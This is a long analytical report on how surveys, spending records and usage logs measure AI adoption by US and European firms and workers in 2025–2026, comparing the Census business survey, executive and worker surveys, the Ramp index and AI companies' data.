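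Allen suggests that respondents to the Census survey may still think of substantial use when they read the broader question. Many of the firms that saw the new wording in November had answered the old one in the summer. The Bureau's annual sample ended on July 26, 2026, and the firms in the next one had not seen the old wording for at least a year, if ever. The new sample's first adoption rate was 21.8%, compared with 21.5% from the last panel of the old sample. The rate should have jumped with the new sample if habit had been holding it down by much.

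The projection is probably the weakest part of the comparison because it assumes that American and European firms mean the same thing by "production". The European questionnaire's examples of production are predictive maintenance, computer vision that finds defects, drones and assembly robots. An advertising agency that drafts copy with AI might not see itself in those examples. In the United States, the old question's adoption rate of 10% was more than half of the new question's 17.3%, but only about a fifth of European firms that use AI use it for production. When the Bureau's second supplement asked about functions one by one, production was among the least common, according to *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*. Many American firms must therefore have answered yes to the old question because they used AI for marketing, writing or analysis. Multiplying their answers by the European ratio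 counts those uses twice.

For that reason, 34% is probably too high an estimate for early 2025, and 45.4% is almost certainly too high for October. But 17% is too low as a measure of any AI use in US firms. In the second supplement, workers used AI in 23% of firms, but only 18% of firms used it in a business function, so at least 5% of firms had workers using AI but did not report using it in any function.

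Europe's series also has a break, but a smaller one. The broad rate was about 8% in both 2021 and 2023, 14% in 2024 and 20% in 2025, when the statistical offices added tools that generate pictures, video or sound to the list. Bick and colleagues point out that a firm using only such tools would have counted as a non-user in 2024 and as a user in 2025. The addition is unlikely to have changed the growth rate much, since firms that make pictures with AI often use it to write text as well, and the rate had already risen by six points the year before without any new category.

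### The readings for 2026

The Bureau publishes a new figure every two weeks. Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks*, a consultancy's page on the Census data, has all of them since the change of wording. Readings twelve weeks apart come from the same panel of firms, as long as the annual sample stays the same:

| Two weeks ending | Firms using AI | Who answered, and which question |
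|---|---|---|
| November 16, 2025 | 17.3% | First panel to get the new question |
| February 8, 2026 | 17.5% | Same panel |
| May 3, 2026 | 19.5% | Same panel |
| July 26, 2026 | 21.8% | First panel of a new annual sample |
| October 4, 2026 | 24.6% | Last panel asked about "AI" |
| November 1, 2026 | 25.0% | Question reworded again |

Consecutive readings come from different panels, so comparing them can mislead. The rate was 18.9% in late January and 17.5% two weeks later, but the panel that reported 17.5% had reported 17.3% in November. Willison uses a six-survey average, which avoids this problem by covering every panel once.

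Growth seems to have sped up in the second half of the year. The rate rose 1.7 points in the twelve weeks to July 12 and 3.1 points in the twelve weeks to October 4. The first increase was measured within one panel, but the second compares the old annual sample with the new one, so some of the acceleration may come from the change of firms. A forecaster could normally settle this by waiting for the new sample's second round, but the Bureau changed the wording again when that round began on October 19.

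This time the Bureau changed the wording because of an executive order on federal terminology. The question now asks about "Super Intelligence or SI", with a note that this is the new name for AI. Willison found the new language absurd but hoped the note would prevent confusion. The Bureau also replaced the examples, which now include generative tools for marketing, product design or coding; customer service agents; and forecasting or pricing. The unfamiliar name might put some firms off, while the fuller examples might remind others of something they use.

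The national rate hardly changed, going from 24.6% to 24.2% and then to 25.0%. Both new readings were about 2.5 points higher than those from the same panels twelve weeks earlier. The two effects could be cancelling out, or both could be small. In health care and social assistance, the rate dropped from 27.6% to 24.6% and then recovered slightly to 25.3%, but that is within ordinary sampling error for a sector. So far the national figures give no reason to treat October 2026 as a break like the one in November 2025, though a forecaster should be careful with sector figures until more readings are in.

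Conclusions from this series can become outdated within months. In May the Bureau reported that AI use had risen since December among firms with at least 20 employees but hadn't changed significantly among smaller ones. Fewer than 20% of firms with one to four employees used AI at the time, but by October their six-survey average was 23.3%.

### Were the low early figures misread?

Several early papers treated firm adoption rates of 5% to 7% as evidence that AI was spreading slowly among businesses, and tried to explain why workers reported much higher use. The St. Louis Fed attributes most of that gap to the narrow question that firms were asked.

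The argument is sound about the level of adoption. Even compared with the Bureau's new question alone, the old one missed about two fifths of the firms that used AI. Any forecast that used 10% as the share of firms using AI in September 2025 started far too low.

Question wording matters less to conclusions about the first year or so after ChatGPT's release in late 2022. In early 2024, Bonney and colleagues concluded that generative AI had not yet led to "an explosion of AI use among businesses". Their latest rate was 5.4%. Multiplying it by 1.7, a crude adjustment but good enough for a national figure, gives about 9%, still a small minority. The broad European question produced a rate of only 14% at the start of that year. So Bonney and colleagues' conclusion about the level of use would have held under a broader question too.

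The old survey question was too narrow, but its results still showed rapid growth in AI adoption. Bonney and colleagues measured a rise from 3.7% to 5.4% in five months, an increase of 46%. Goldschlag reports that the rate more than doubled, from 4.6% at the beginning of 2024 to 10% in September 2025. The low level of adoption in these data was therefore not evidence of slow growth.

Goldschlag still called diffusion "quite low" in many sectors after the change, since even in the information sector, which had the highest adoption, more than six in ten firms did not use AI for any function. He compared this with older technologies. The share of employed adults who used a computer at work took thirteen years to double, from about 25% in 1984 to 50% in 1997. The comparison is loose because one measure counts workers and the other counts firms, but AI compares well on speed. The share of firms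 using it rose by more than two fifths in the first eleven months of the new question. Adoption in late 2025 was low but growing quickly, so both sides of the argument can cite the same numbers.

In September 2025 the investment firm Apollo Global Management published a chart of the Census data under a title that said AI adoption was trending down at large companies. The rate for firms with at least 250 employees had fallen from about 14% to 12%. By Allen's figures, firms that size make up only about 2% of the survey's responses, or roughly 440 in each two-week round. With so few responses, a single reading of 13% has a margin of error of about three points either way, so a two-point dip is weak evidence of a decline. The Census Bureau dropped the old question within weeks, so no later reading could confirm or refute the decline. Under the new question, the rate for large firms rose from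 about 30% in February 2026 to 40.7% in October.

The old wording may also have distorted the reasons firms gave for not using AI. In the first supplement, 80.9% of the firms that didn't expect to use it within six months said that AI was not applicable to their business. But they had just been asked about producing goods or services, and a dry cleaner can sincerely think that AI has nothing to do with cleaning clothes and still use a chatbot to answer customers' emails. The figure therefore doesn't necessarily mean that most small businesses would never adopt AI.

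## Why firms, executives and workers give different answers

Even with the question settled, adoption rates depend on who answers and on whether the survey counts firms or people. Allen collects estimates from three U.S. surveys at the end of 2025. In the Census business survey, about 18% of firms used AI in December. In the worker survey, about 41% of workers used generative AI for their jobs in November. In the executive survey, also from November, firms that used AI employed about 78% of workers, and firms that used large language models (the software behind chatbots) employed about 54%. AI use can't have changed much in a month, so nearly all of the difference must come from the surveys themselves.

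### Counting firms or counting employees

A firm-weighted rate is the share of firms that use AI, each firm counting once. An employment-weighted rate is the share of employees who work at firms that use AI, so a firm with 10,000 staff counts a thousand times as much as one with ten. If we group firms by size, the formulas are:

Firm-weighted rate = sum over size classes of (share of all firms × adoption rate in the class)

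Employment-weighted rate = sum over size classes of (share of all employees × adoption rate in the class)

The two rates differ widely in the United States because a few large firms employ most workers. Firms with 250 or more employees make up 0.9% of firms but 56.2% of employment, according to Bureau of Labor Statistics figures that Allen cites. The table below combines Allen's shares with adoption rates for each size class. The rates for the two larger classes are the U.S. Census Bureau's for May 2026, and those for the two smaller classes are assumptions that fit the national total.

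| Employees | Share of firms | Share of employment | Adoption rate | Adds to firm-weighted rate | Adds to employment-weighted rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1–49 | 95% | 26.6% | 17.5% | 16.6 points | 4.7 points |
| 50–99 | 2.6% | 7.6% | 26% | 0.7 points | 2.0 points |
| 100–249 | 1.5% | 9.7% | 32% | 0.5 points | 3.1 points |
| 250 or more | 0.9% | 56.2% | 37% | 0.3 points | 20.8 points |
| All | 100% | 100% | | about 18% | about 31% |

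These totals are close to the published ones. *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*, which covers the Census Bureau's second AI supplement, gives 18% for firms and 32% weighted by employment. The match is partly luck, since the large firms' rate was only about 30% in February, which would lower the employment-weighted total to 27%. The gap between 27% and 32% probably arises because the top size class includes both firms with 300 staff and firms with 300,000, and adoption is higher among the largest.

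Changes at large companies barely affect firm-weighted adoption rates. If adoption among firms with 250 or more employees rose by ten points and nothing else changed, the firm-weighted rate would rise by less than a tenth of a point and the employment-weighted rate by 5.6 points. A forecaster who watches the headline Census figure can therefore miss a large change in the number of people an employer's AI could affect.

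The ratio between the employment-weighted rate and the share of firms using AI also varies. Yotzov and colleagues cite a 2019 government survey in which 3% of firms, employing 13% of workers, used AI, so the employment-weighted rate was about four times as high. In the Census business survey of February 2024, the rates were 5% of firms and 9% weighted by employment, less than a twofold difference. AI use was apparently more concentrated in large companies before chatbots made it cheap for small ones.

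### Weighting explains less than a quarter of the gap

Allen thinks that differences in the mix of firms sampled, combined with higher adoption at large firms, probably explain a considerable share of the gap between the Census and executive surveys. The Census survey's employment-weighted rate, which his note doesn't use, can be used to test this. Weighting by employment raises the Census figure from 18% to 32%, closing 14 of the 60 points between it and the executives' 78%. With both surveys weighted the same way, a gap of 46 points remains.

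Removing the weights from the executive survey doesn't close the gap either. The unweighted rate of 69.4% still overstates adoption by the typical firm, because 27.4% of the responses come from firms with 250 or more employees. Firms with fewer than 100 employees supplied 53.1% of the responses. Even if every larger firm in the sample used AI, about 42% of these smaller firms must also have used it for the total to reach 69.4%. Allen reports that the two smallest size classes had fairly similar rates, so 42% is a reasonable minimum for both. Reweighting the survey to match the real mix of American firms would therefore still show at least 44% of firms using AI, more than twice the Census figure.

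Part of the remaining gap arises because the executive survey lists seven technologies, including robotics, machine learning for data processing and "other", and counts a firm that ticks any of them. Bick and colleagues note that the Census Bureau's first AI supplement, which used a list and a longer recall period, found 8.8% adoption when the standard question found 5.0%. If a list raised the employment-weighted rate by the same proportion, it would go from 32% to 56%. The increase would probably be smaller, since a higher starting rate has less room to grow, so at least about 20 points would still need another explanation.

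### What executives know and what they count

About 70% of the executive survey's respondents are chief executives, finance chiefs or other senior managers. Yotzov and colleagues argued in an earlier version of their paper that people who answer the Census survey are typically not executives and may not know about their firm's AI. *Who Adopts AI?*, a study of Danish firms and workers, provides some support for this. It found that managers and highly skilled workers were the most likely to be aware of AI use at their workplace.

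But ignorance can't explain the same gap in Germany. The European Union's official survey goes to the manager responsible for IT, who should know, and found that 26% of German firms used AI in early 2025. In January 2026, the German central bank's panel of executives put the share at 65%. Bick and colleagues compared the two surveys by technology. For text generation, the executives' rate was 46% and the official rate was 9%. For robotics and autonomous vehicles, the executives' rates were 4% and 3%, while the official survey, which combines them, found 2%.

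The executives' figures are weighted by employment and almost a year newer, so some gap is to be expected. The figure in the UK version of the executive survey rose from 61% to 71% between early 2025 and the following winter, and a similar rise in Germany would account for about a quarter of the 39-point gap. The variation across technologies is more informative. The gap is widest for text generation, which a firm can start using when one person opens a chatbot, whereas it is clear whether a firm has a robot on the floor. This suggests that many executives count light use that an IT manager leaves out, though text generation also spread fast between the surveys.

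The order of the questions may make executives more likely to say that their firm uses AI. They report how often they personally use AI before they report whether their firm does. Someone who has just reported using a chatbot for an hour a week may find it odd to say that the firm doesn't use AI. Bick and colleagues suggest dropping the personal question to see whether the reported rate of firm use falls.

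Executives may also want to look modern, as Allen suggests, but simple boasting doesn't easily explain the rest of their answers. About nine in ten told Yotzov and colleagues that AI had had no effect on their firm's employment over the past three years, and a similar share reported no effect on productivity. An executive who wanted to impress the central bank could easily have claimed a small gain. They are more optimistic about the next three years, expecting AI to raise productivity by an average of 1.4%. Pressure to look modern may therefore affect their forecasts more than their reports of current use, but nobody has measured its effect on either.

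Other surveys of executives also produce high figures. In the Dallas Fed's *Special Questions* (2026), two thirds of 313 responding Texas firms used AI in May. According to the Richmond Fed's *How Might AI Change the Workplace?* (2026), nearly 60% of firms whose finance chiefs responded had invested in AI in 2025, as had 80% of the large firms. Investment ought to be a stricter test than use, because a firm that relies on free chatbots has invested nothing. The high investment figure therefore suggests that firms in executive panels really do use more AI than those in the Census sample, and that loose counting doesn't fully explain the gap. However, these surveys don't independently confirm a national rate, because they all rely on executives who agree to take part. The Richmond Fed's sample also included members of a financial executives' association and Duke University alumni in finance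 and technology.

### Headline rates and hours of use

The surveys agree much more closely on how much people use AI than on whether firms use it. The executives use AI for an average of 1.5 hours a week (1.7 in the United States), counting the 28% who don't use it. Another 41% use it for up to an hour, and 7% for more than five hours.

Bick and colleagues estimated that American workers, including those who never used generative AI, spent an average of 5.2% of their working hours using it in early 2026, or about two hours of a 40-hour week. This estimate and the one for executives are both rough, because respondents chose from ranges such as "1 to 5 hours" and the researchers assigned a number to each. Still, the two are within half an hour of each other, while the headline rates run from 18% to 78%.

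Productivity forecasts should start from the hours workers spend using AI. If AI saved the average American worker as much time as they spent using it, the saving would be about 5% of working time. Workers report saving less than that, 2.3% of all hours. Someone who saw only that 78% of employees work at firms that use AI could easily expect far larger savings.

### Use by the firm and use by its workers

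In the second Census supplement, 18% of firms used AI in a business function and 23% had workers who used it for their tasks, but the two groups overlap only partly. A firm can have software that prices its products automatically while no employee uses AI for a task, and an employee can write letters with a chatbot at a firm that has not adopted AI. The share of firms with at least one kind of use is therefore more than 23%, and could in theory be as high as 41% if no firm had both.

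Weighted by employment, 41% of firms have workers who use AI. The worker survey also found that 41% of workers use generative AI, but the two figures conflict. If 41% of workers use AI, the firms that employ them must account for more than 41% of employment, unless every worker at those firms uses AI.

In practice, many people at firms that use AI don't use it themselves. Bick, Blandin and colleagues (2026) found in *What Work Does Generative AI Do?* that fewer than half of workers in most occupations use generative AI. If half the staff used it at firms where anyone did, those firms would have to employ about 82% of workers to match the worker survey. That is twice the Census figure and close to the executives' 78%. The worker survey includes government employees and the self-employed, whom the Census survey mostly leaves out, but they would have to use AI far more than other workers to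 account for a gap this large.

The most likely explanation is that the one person who fills in the Census form doesn't see much of what colleagues do. The worker survey has weaknesses too. Its respondents receive a small payment and come from a commercial online panel, whose members may be more enthusiastic about chatbots than other people. But its results closely match government surveys on earnings, working hours and industry, and its estimate of ChatGPT use matches a survey that recruited people by postal address. The worker survey also misses AI that respondents don't notice, such as the summaries in search results, so the researchers treat their rates as a lower bound.

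Employees' answers about their employers narrow the range further. In early 2026, 42% of American employees said that their employer both encouraged them to use AI and gave them tools for it. A firm that does this uses AI by any reasonable definition, so if these employees are right, the employment-weighted rate should be at least 42%, and the Census survey's 32% is too low. The executives' 78% is harder to test, because a firm can run AI that most of its staff never use.

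### Staff who use AI without approval

Unsanctioned use is a natural explanation for the gap between workers and firms, since managers can't report what staff hide. Allen doubts that it still matters much for the comparison, because executives now report such high rates. His argument is weaker for generative AI, because a company may count among the 78% for using machine learning in its warehouse while its office staff use unapproved chatbots. Firms whose executives reported using language models employ only 54% of workers. If all the workers who use generative AI were at those firms, three quarters of the firms' staff would have to use it, which is implausible given how shallow use is within most occupations. Some generative AI users at other firms work where only AI image generators are used, which the executive survey lists separately, but others are probably using chatbots that their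 executives don't know about.

Evidence from Germany points to a good deal of informal AI use. *Employees Use AI*, a summary by the research institute ZEW of a study for the labour ministry, reports that more than half of German employees use AI at work and that employers did not introduce most of the applications. *Low Barriers, High Stakes* (Arntz, Baum and colleagues, 2026) examines both formal and informal use, and Bick and colleagues cite its finding that employees are almost twice as likely to use AI programs that their firm has formally introduced. Informal use can still make up most of the total if few firms have formally introduced AI.

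Unauthorized use seems to make up a smaller share of AI use in the United States. In the seven-country worker survey, about 10% of employees whose employer offered no encouragement, tools or training used AI. In the United States, 44% of employees had no such support. This implies that about 4% of American employees use AI without their employer's support, roughly a tenth of all who use it. In Italy, 70% had no support and 26% used AI, so the same calculation gives more than a quarter. These numbers are rough, because the 10% is an average over seven countries and lack of support isn't the same as lack of permission. Even if 20% of unsupported American employees used AI, about four in five American users would have some support from their employer.

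Workers' hidden use of AI explains part of the gap between what workers and firms report, especially in Europe. It can't explain why executives report more AI use than the Census survey does, because both should miss use that staff conceal.

### Whether the United States is ahead of Europe

Bick and colleagues asked workers in the United States and six European countries the same question in January and February 2026. They found that 43% of American workers used generative AI for their jobs, compared with 32% in the European countries, where rates ranged from 26% in Italy to 36% in the United Kingdom. Official surveys of firms gave the opposite ranking, with 17% for the United States and 20% for the European Union.

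The researchers resolve the puzzle by comparing only AI use for producing goods or services, which both firm surveys covered. On that measure, the United States led 7% to 4% in early 2025, and only Sweden and Austria had higher rates.

Firm size explains most of Europe's small lead on the broad measure. The European survey leaves out firms with fewer than ten employees, and excluding them from the American survey raises its November 2025 rate from 17.3% to 19.4%, close to Europe's 20%. But the European figure is more than half a year older, so Europe's lead in November was probably larger than this comparison suggests. The broad firm surveys alone are not enough to rank the two.

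The worker surveys are a better basis for ranking countries. American workers also spend a larger share of their hours using AI, about double the share in Britain, Sweden and the Netherlands and more than triple that in Germany, France and Italy. The lead is growing. The American rate rose 3.6 points between mid-2025 and early 2026, compared with about one point or less in Germany, France and Italy.

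Just over half of the gap in worker adoption comes from differences in the kinds of jobs, firms and workers each country has. Sweden would match the United States if it had the same mix. When Bick and colleagues added whether employers encourage workers to use AI, it alone accounted for 80% of the average gap. The shares overlap, presumably because the industries and large firms that use AI most also encourage it most. But workers reported both their own use and their employer's encouragement, and someone who uses AI daily is more likely to have noticed a company email recommending it, so the result doesn't prove that European employers could close the gap by encouraging AI use.

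Within Europe, surveys of firms and workers rank countries similarly. The correlation between firm and worker adoption is 0.73 across 33 countries and 0.75 across countries and industries together. So a forecaster can often use either kind of survey to identify the leading countries and industries, as long as the survey asked the same questions in every country.

### Choosing a survey for a forecast

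Allen recommends the Census business survey for measuring the share of businesses that use AI, and the worker survey for the share of the workforce that uses generative AI at work. He treats the executive survey as a good upper bound on access to AI tools at work. But workers at firms that have adopted nothing can still open a free chatbot, so access could exceed that bound. The best survey for a forecast depends on which quantity drives the outcome.

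| Forecasting question | Best source | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| How many businesses will use AI? | Census business survey, firm-weighted | Probably too low, even with the broader question |
| How many people will use generative AI at work? | Worker survey | Misses AI that users don't notice |
| How many employees work at firms that use AI? | Census survey for the low end, executive survey for the high end | A range of 32% to 78% |
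| How much could AI raise productivity? | Hours of use and time saved, from workers | Workers' own estimates |

The surveys also give different growth rates. The Census rate, measured with the survey's old wording, grew by 68% in the year to September 2025, while the worker survey's rate for use at work grew by 31% in the year to November. But the Census rate started much lower, so it gained only 3.9 percentage points, compared with 9.7 for the worker rate. Applying the Census survey's 68% growth to the workers' 41% would predict that 69% of workers would use generative AI a year later, whereas another gain of 9.7 points would take the share to about 50%.

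The worker survey is the best of the three for measuring growth in AI use up to late 2025. It had asked about generative AI every quarter since August 2024, while the Census series had a break and the American executives had answered the AI questions only once. Even so, small changes to the worker survey can affect its results. In August 2025 the researchers asked half of the respondents whether they had heard of generative AI before asking whether they used it, and this group reported less use than the other half, possibly because some people said they hadn't heard of it in the hope of a shorter questionnaire. The earlier waves had all asked the questions in that order, so a forecaster should use adjusted figures for them, or growth will look faster than it was.

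In surveys of executives, hours of use measure growth better than the share of firms using AI, which is already high. In Britain that share rose by about a sixth between early 2025 and the following winter, while executives' own use rose by about half, from 0.9 to 1.4 hours a week. In Texas the share was two thirds in both December 2025 and May 2026, even though the national Census rate was still rising. Some of the Texas firms that had already adopted AI may well have been using it more, but a yes-or-no question doesn't measure that.

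## Usage logs and spending records as a check

Customers create payment records and usage logs by buying or using a product, so these sources avoid the memory and wording problems of surveys. But each dataset covers only one company's customers, and that company decides which payments or conversations count as AI use.

### What Ramp's index counts

Ramp builds its monthly index with software that reads merchant names and receipt line items, and counts a firm as an adopter in any month the firm pays any amount for an AI product (Ramp, 2026). Ramp's *The Census Bureau was undercounting business AI adoption*, published in January 2026, gave a rate of 46.6% for December 2025, compared with about 18% in the Census business survey.

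The Bureau's 18% figure already came from its broader question, so the narrow wording that Ramp had criticised for nearly a year can't explain the gap of nearly 29 points.

Ramp's customer mix is a better explanation. When it launched the index, Ramp (2025) conceded that firms already on its platform are more likely to adopt AI. Software startups make up less than 10% of its active customers, but Ramp describes its customers as larger than most US firms, faster-growing and "tech-forward". In March 2026, 80% of its venture-backed customers paid for AI, compared with 50.4% of all its customers, according to Ramp's *As AI adoption crosses 50%, the tokenmaxxing economy splits off and up* (2026).

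Reweighting the index to match the size or industry mix of American firms would not remove this effect. In September 2026, Ramp's rate was 55.9% overall, 65.7% for large businesses and 50.0% for small ones. Even the small-business rate was about twice the Census rate of 24.6% in early October. Of the seven sectors Ramp lists, accommodation and food has the lowest rate, 33.0%, which is still above the Census rate for the whole economy. Most of the gap must therefore come from differences between Ramp's customers and other firms of the same size or in the same industry, or from differences in what the two sources count.

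JPMorganChase, whose business customers are more typical than Ramp's, reports a much lower rate. Its *Understanding the use of AI among small businesses* (2026) covers 4.6 million firms with Chase business accounts. By the end of 2025, 17.7% of all these firms and 26.1% of those with employees had paid for AI. Ramp's figure for December 2025 was 46.6%, nearly twice the rate for Chase customers with employees, even though JPMorganChase uses a looser measure. It counts any firm that has ever paid for AI, and its list of more than 500 tools includes marketing software that predates chatbots.

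### Paying without using, and using without paying

Ramp counts a company as an adopter every month it pays for an AI subscription, even if nobody uses it. Payments for tokens are better evidence of use because they depend on how much text the models process. Ramp tracks tokens, but only for customers who connect their AI accounts to one of its products.

Payment patterns also show how many firms have only experimented with AI. JPMorganChase found about 1.8 regular payers for every sporadic one in 2025, so more than a third of paying firms paid only sporadically. Ramp's index drops a firm when it stops paying, while JPMorganChase's adoption rate keeps counting it and so would not fall even if every firm stopped using AI. But Ramp's rule can miss regular customers. Read literally, it would count a firm that pays once a year in only one month of the twelve, unless Ramp spreads the payment over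 the year.

Ramp says its index probably misses businesses that get Gemini, Google's chatbot, at no extra cost with their office software, and it doesn't count employees' personal accounts. The index therefore likely understates use among Ramp's customers, unless unused subscriptions are very common. However, it almost certainly overstates paid use among American firms in general.

Chase's *Small Business Pulse* (2026) reports that in July 2026, 83% of about 700 small business owners said they used AI, while about 16% of Chase's small businesses paid for it with a Chase business credit card. The difference between these figures isn't the share of free users. The survey also covered owners who bank elsewhere, and it counted AI features inside other software. The card figure leaves out other payment methods and businesses with less than two years of account history, and JPMorganChase found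 that new businesses take up AI fastest.

Ramp has a commercial interest in these numbers. Its products include tools for controlling AI spending, and its lead economist, Ara Kharazian, has written that it wants to be "the most credible source on how companies spend and operate". He says Ramp doesn't sell the data, and Ramp publishes breakdowns that let others reweight the index. Its commercial interest shows more in how it presents the numbers. A chart in its spring 2026 report labels the 50.4% as a share of "U.S. businesses", although it covers only Ramp's customers. Kharazian also suggests that these customers' behaviour shows where other businesses are heading, a forecast that the payments can't establish.

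### How AI companies classify conversations

AI companies have records of actual use. Anthropic's Economic Index covers conversations with its chatbot Claude, sessions with its agent products, and requests that customers' software sends directly to Anthropic, but not use of Claude through other companies' cloud services. In its January report, Anthropic (2026) describes asking Claude set questions about anonymised transcripts, such as whether a conversation was for work, education or personal purposes. In its June report, Anthropic (2026) classified around 35% of chats as personal on weekdays and nearly 50% at weekends. A count of all conversations is therefore a poor measure of AI use at work.

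OpenAI's *Signals individual data* (2026) sorts a sample of messages from free and paid personal ChatGPT accounts by topic and by whether the user is asking for information, getting a task done or expressing a view. It excludes company accounts and Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, so OpenAI warns that it probably underrepresents business use. If a company moves its staff from personal accounts to a company plan, their messages drop out of the data even if their AI use hasn't fallen.

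OpenAI's 2025 study drew 1.58 million messages from over 1.1 million conversations, according to *What ChatGPT Users Want*, and a sample that large has little random error. Classification is a much bigger problem, as Bick and colleagues found when they compared the worker survey with logs from Claude, ChatGPT and Microsoft's Copilot. All four sources sorted AI use into the tasks in O*NET, a US government database of occupations, but no two sources had a correlation above 0.4.

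The researchers attribute much of the disagreement to missing information about users' jobs. An O*NET task combines an activity with its purpose in an occupation. A lawyer who polishes a contract is drafting a legal document, but a classifier that sees only the text may label the chat as editing. More than 15% of ChatGPT conversations were classified as "Edit written materials or documents", a task found in the occupations of only 2.4% of workers. The ten most common tasks made up 46% to 61% of use in the logs, compared with 22% in the survey. The results are more consistent for basic activities, with writing ranked first in both the ChatGPT logs and earlier rounds of the worker survey.

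Anthropic's June report shows the same problem. In the company's survey of Claude users, 23% were managers, but its classifier assigned only 4% of sessions to management. Anthropic suggests that managers use Claude for things other than management. A forecaster who relied on the logs to judge which occupations use AI most would badly underestimate managers' use.

### Scaling logs to a population

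A log contains no information about people who don't use the product, so a company needs outside data to turn it into an adoption rate. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) divides each state's share of Claude use by its share of the working-age population. The District of Columbia had the highest ratio, 3.82. The ratio can't show how many residents use Claude, because a few heavy users can raise it as much as many light ones.

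Microsoft estimates the share of people who use AI, starting from telemetry, the data that software automatically sends back about its use. This telemetry shows whether Microsoft's users use ChatGPT, Gemini, Claude, Copilot and other AI services. *Measuring AI Diffusion* (Misra, Wang and colleagues, 2025) adjusted the data for access to computers and for use on phones, and produced national rates for 147 economies. Microsoft's *The state of global AI diffusion in 2026* (2026) reports a US rate of 31.3% for the first quarter of that year.

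Misra, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring AI Diffusion Across U.S. Geographies*, extended the method to American counties. They kept users with at least 90 minutes of usage time in a month, to filter out bots and passing traffic, and located them by internet address. Many counties have too few users for a reliable rate, so the researchers combined each county's data with a prediction:

log-odds of a county's rate = national baseline + effect of age mix and urbanisation + state effect + effect of neighbouring counties + noise

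The odds are the number of users per non-user, and the log-odds are their logarithm. The estimate stays close to the data in a large county, but in Harding County, New Mexico, which has 635 people, it comes almost entirely from the other terms. The researchers then adjusted for access to computers, phones and broadband, and multiplied all the county rates by the same number so that their average matched Microsoft's national estimate. The county figures therefore add no evidence about the national rate.

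The published patterns also come partly from the model. Microsoft reports a rate of 32.9% in metropolitan counties and 16.2% in rural ones, and higher rates where more of the population is aged 18 to 24. But the model uses urbanisation and age to predict those rates, and rural counties tend to have the least data of their own. The broadband adjustment probably lowers their rates further. The gap may well be real, but a forecaster shouldn't treat the county rates as thousands of independent measurements of it.

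To check the model, the researchers removed each state in turn and predicted its counties' figures using data from the rest of the country. For larger counties, the predictions had a correlation of 0.88 with the full model's estimates and differed from them by 2.0 points on average. Both sets of figures rely on the same telemetry, so this shows that the model is consistent but not that it is accurate. The researchers acknowledge that no independent county data exist and that Microsoft's users may differ from other people.

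### What a billion users means

OpenAI's *From asking to doing* (August 2026) referred to "more than 1 billion people" putting ChatGPT to work, without specifying a period. *Essential ChatGPT Statistics for 2026* (2026), a page by the marketing company Superlines, describes the milestone as a billion weekly active users, up from more than 900 million.

A weekly active user is usually anyone who has used a service at least once in seven days, so a person who asks for one recipe counts as much as a programmer who works with it all day. The number of accounts may also differ from the number of people, since someone may have one account for work and another at home. The figure doesn't show how many people use ChatGPT for their jobs, although OpenAI's phrasing suggests it does.

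Microsoft's global figure for AI use provides a rough check on OpenAI's count of ChatGPT users. Microsoft estimated that 17.8% of the world's working-age population used AI in the first quarter of 2026. About 5.3 billion people are aged 15 to 64, so that is about 940 million users of all AI services, only slightly more than ChatGPT alone had each week at around that time. Both figures can be right only if nearly everyone who uses AI uses ChatGPT every week. Otherwise, either Microsoft's estimate is too low, perhaps because its telemetry comes mostly from desktop and laptop computers, or OpenAI's count includes many second accounts and people outside that age range.

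A paid seat licenses one employee to use a tool but doesn't show that they use it. Firms may also not buy seats for all their staff. The median firm that pays for AI through Ramp spent $15.70 per employee a month in September 2026. JPMorganChase gives $20 to $30 a month as the typical price of an entry-level subscription, so that spending would cover about half to four fifths of the staff.

### Records linked to survey answers

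No published study appears to link a firm's invoices or chat logs to the same firm's answer on an adoption survey, but researchers have linked such records to other data. *How Organizations Use AI* (2026) matches companies' adoption of ChatGPT's enterprise version to their financial accounts, and *A New Look at AI's Impact on Jobs* (Kharazian, Simon and Stevens, 2026) matches Ramp payments to workforce records for 21,559 firms. In the second study, employment grew by roughly 10% after adoption at the firms that spent the most on AI, but did not change significantly at those that spent little. Firms that invest heavily may have been growing anyway, but the result is a reason not to treat all of the index's adopters alike.

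Ramp could fill the gap by asking a sample of its customers the Census question and comparing their answers with their spending records. This would show how much the survey misses firms that pay for AI, and how much the index misses firms that use AI without paying for it.

At least one study directly compares individuals' reports of AI use with usage logs. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, gave 211 undergraduates up to 35 minutes to study an unfamiliar topic and write an essay, and randomly allowed or forbade AI. Allowing it raised the share of students who used AI by 65.9 points according to ChatGPT logs and by 60.9 points according to the students. Reports of how they used it were less accurate. In the logs, 29% had AI draft text and 23% had it edit, but only 17% and 14% reported doing so. Some of that gap may come from how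 the researchers classified the chats. Still, the results modestly support trusting surveys more on whether people use AI than on what they use it for. Workers recalling a whole week may report less accurately than students who have just finished a task.

AI companies have also linked surveys to usage logs, but for other purposes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025), an OpenAI study, mainly asked users whether they saw the chatbot as a tool or a companion. Anthropic linked answers from about 9,700 people to their Claude sessions, but asked how much of their work AI could do rather than how much they used it. Anthropic also excluded anyone with fewer than five sessions, and neither company could survey people who don't use its product. Browsing histories can include those people. PsyPost's *Most people rarely use AI* describes a study of more than 14 million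 website visits in which AI made up less than 1% of most people's browsing, though such data can miss AI use in phone apps.

### Agreement on growth and ranking

Ramp's rate rose by 12.1 points in the year to September 2026, and the Census rate rose by 7.3 points between November 2025 and early October 2026. Comparing these rises in points or percentages isn't fair, because adoption usually follows an S-shaped curve, growing slowly at first, fastest in the middle and slowly again near the ceiling. On the simplest such curve, with a ceiling of 100%, the odds of adoption grow at a constant rate, so sources at different levels can be compared by how fast their odds grow. The worker survey's figures come from Allen.

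| Source | Period | Rate at start | Rate at end | Growth in odds, per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ramp index | September 2025 to September 2026 | 43.8% | 55.9% | 63% |
| Census business survey | November 2025 to October 2026 | 17.3% | 24.6% | about 66% |
| Worker survey, use at work | November 2024 to November 2025 | 31.0% | 40.7% | 53% |

The sources agree far better on growth than on levels, but the near match between Ramp's growth and the Census Bureau's is partly luck. In the year to March 2026, Ramp's rate rose from 35% to 50.4%, an 89% increase in the odds of adoption. It then hardly changed between July (55.7%) and September, as the Census rate began to rise faster. The latest rate, 56.8%, is only about a point above July's (Ramp, 2026). Most of Ramp's customers that are willing to pay for AI may already do so, while slower firms elsewhere are still starting.

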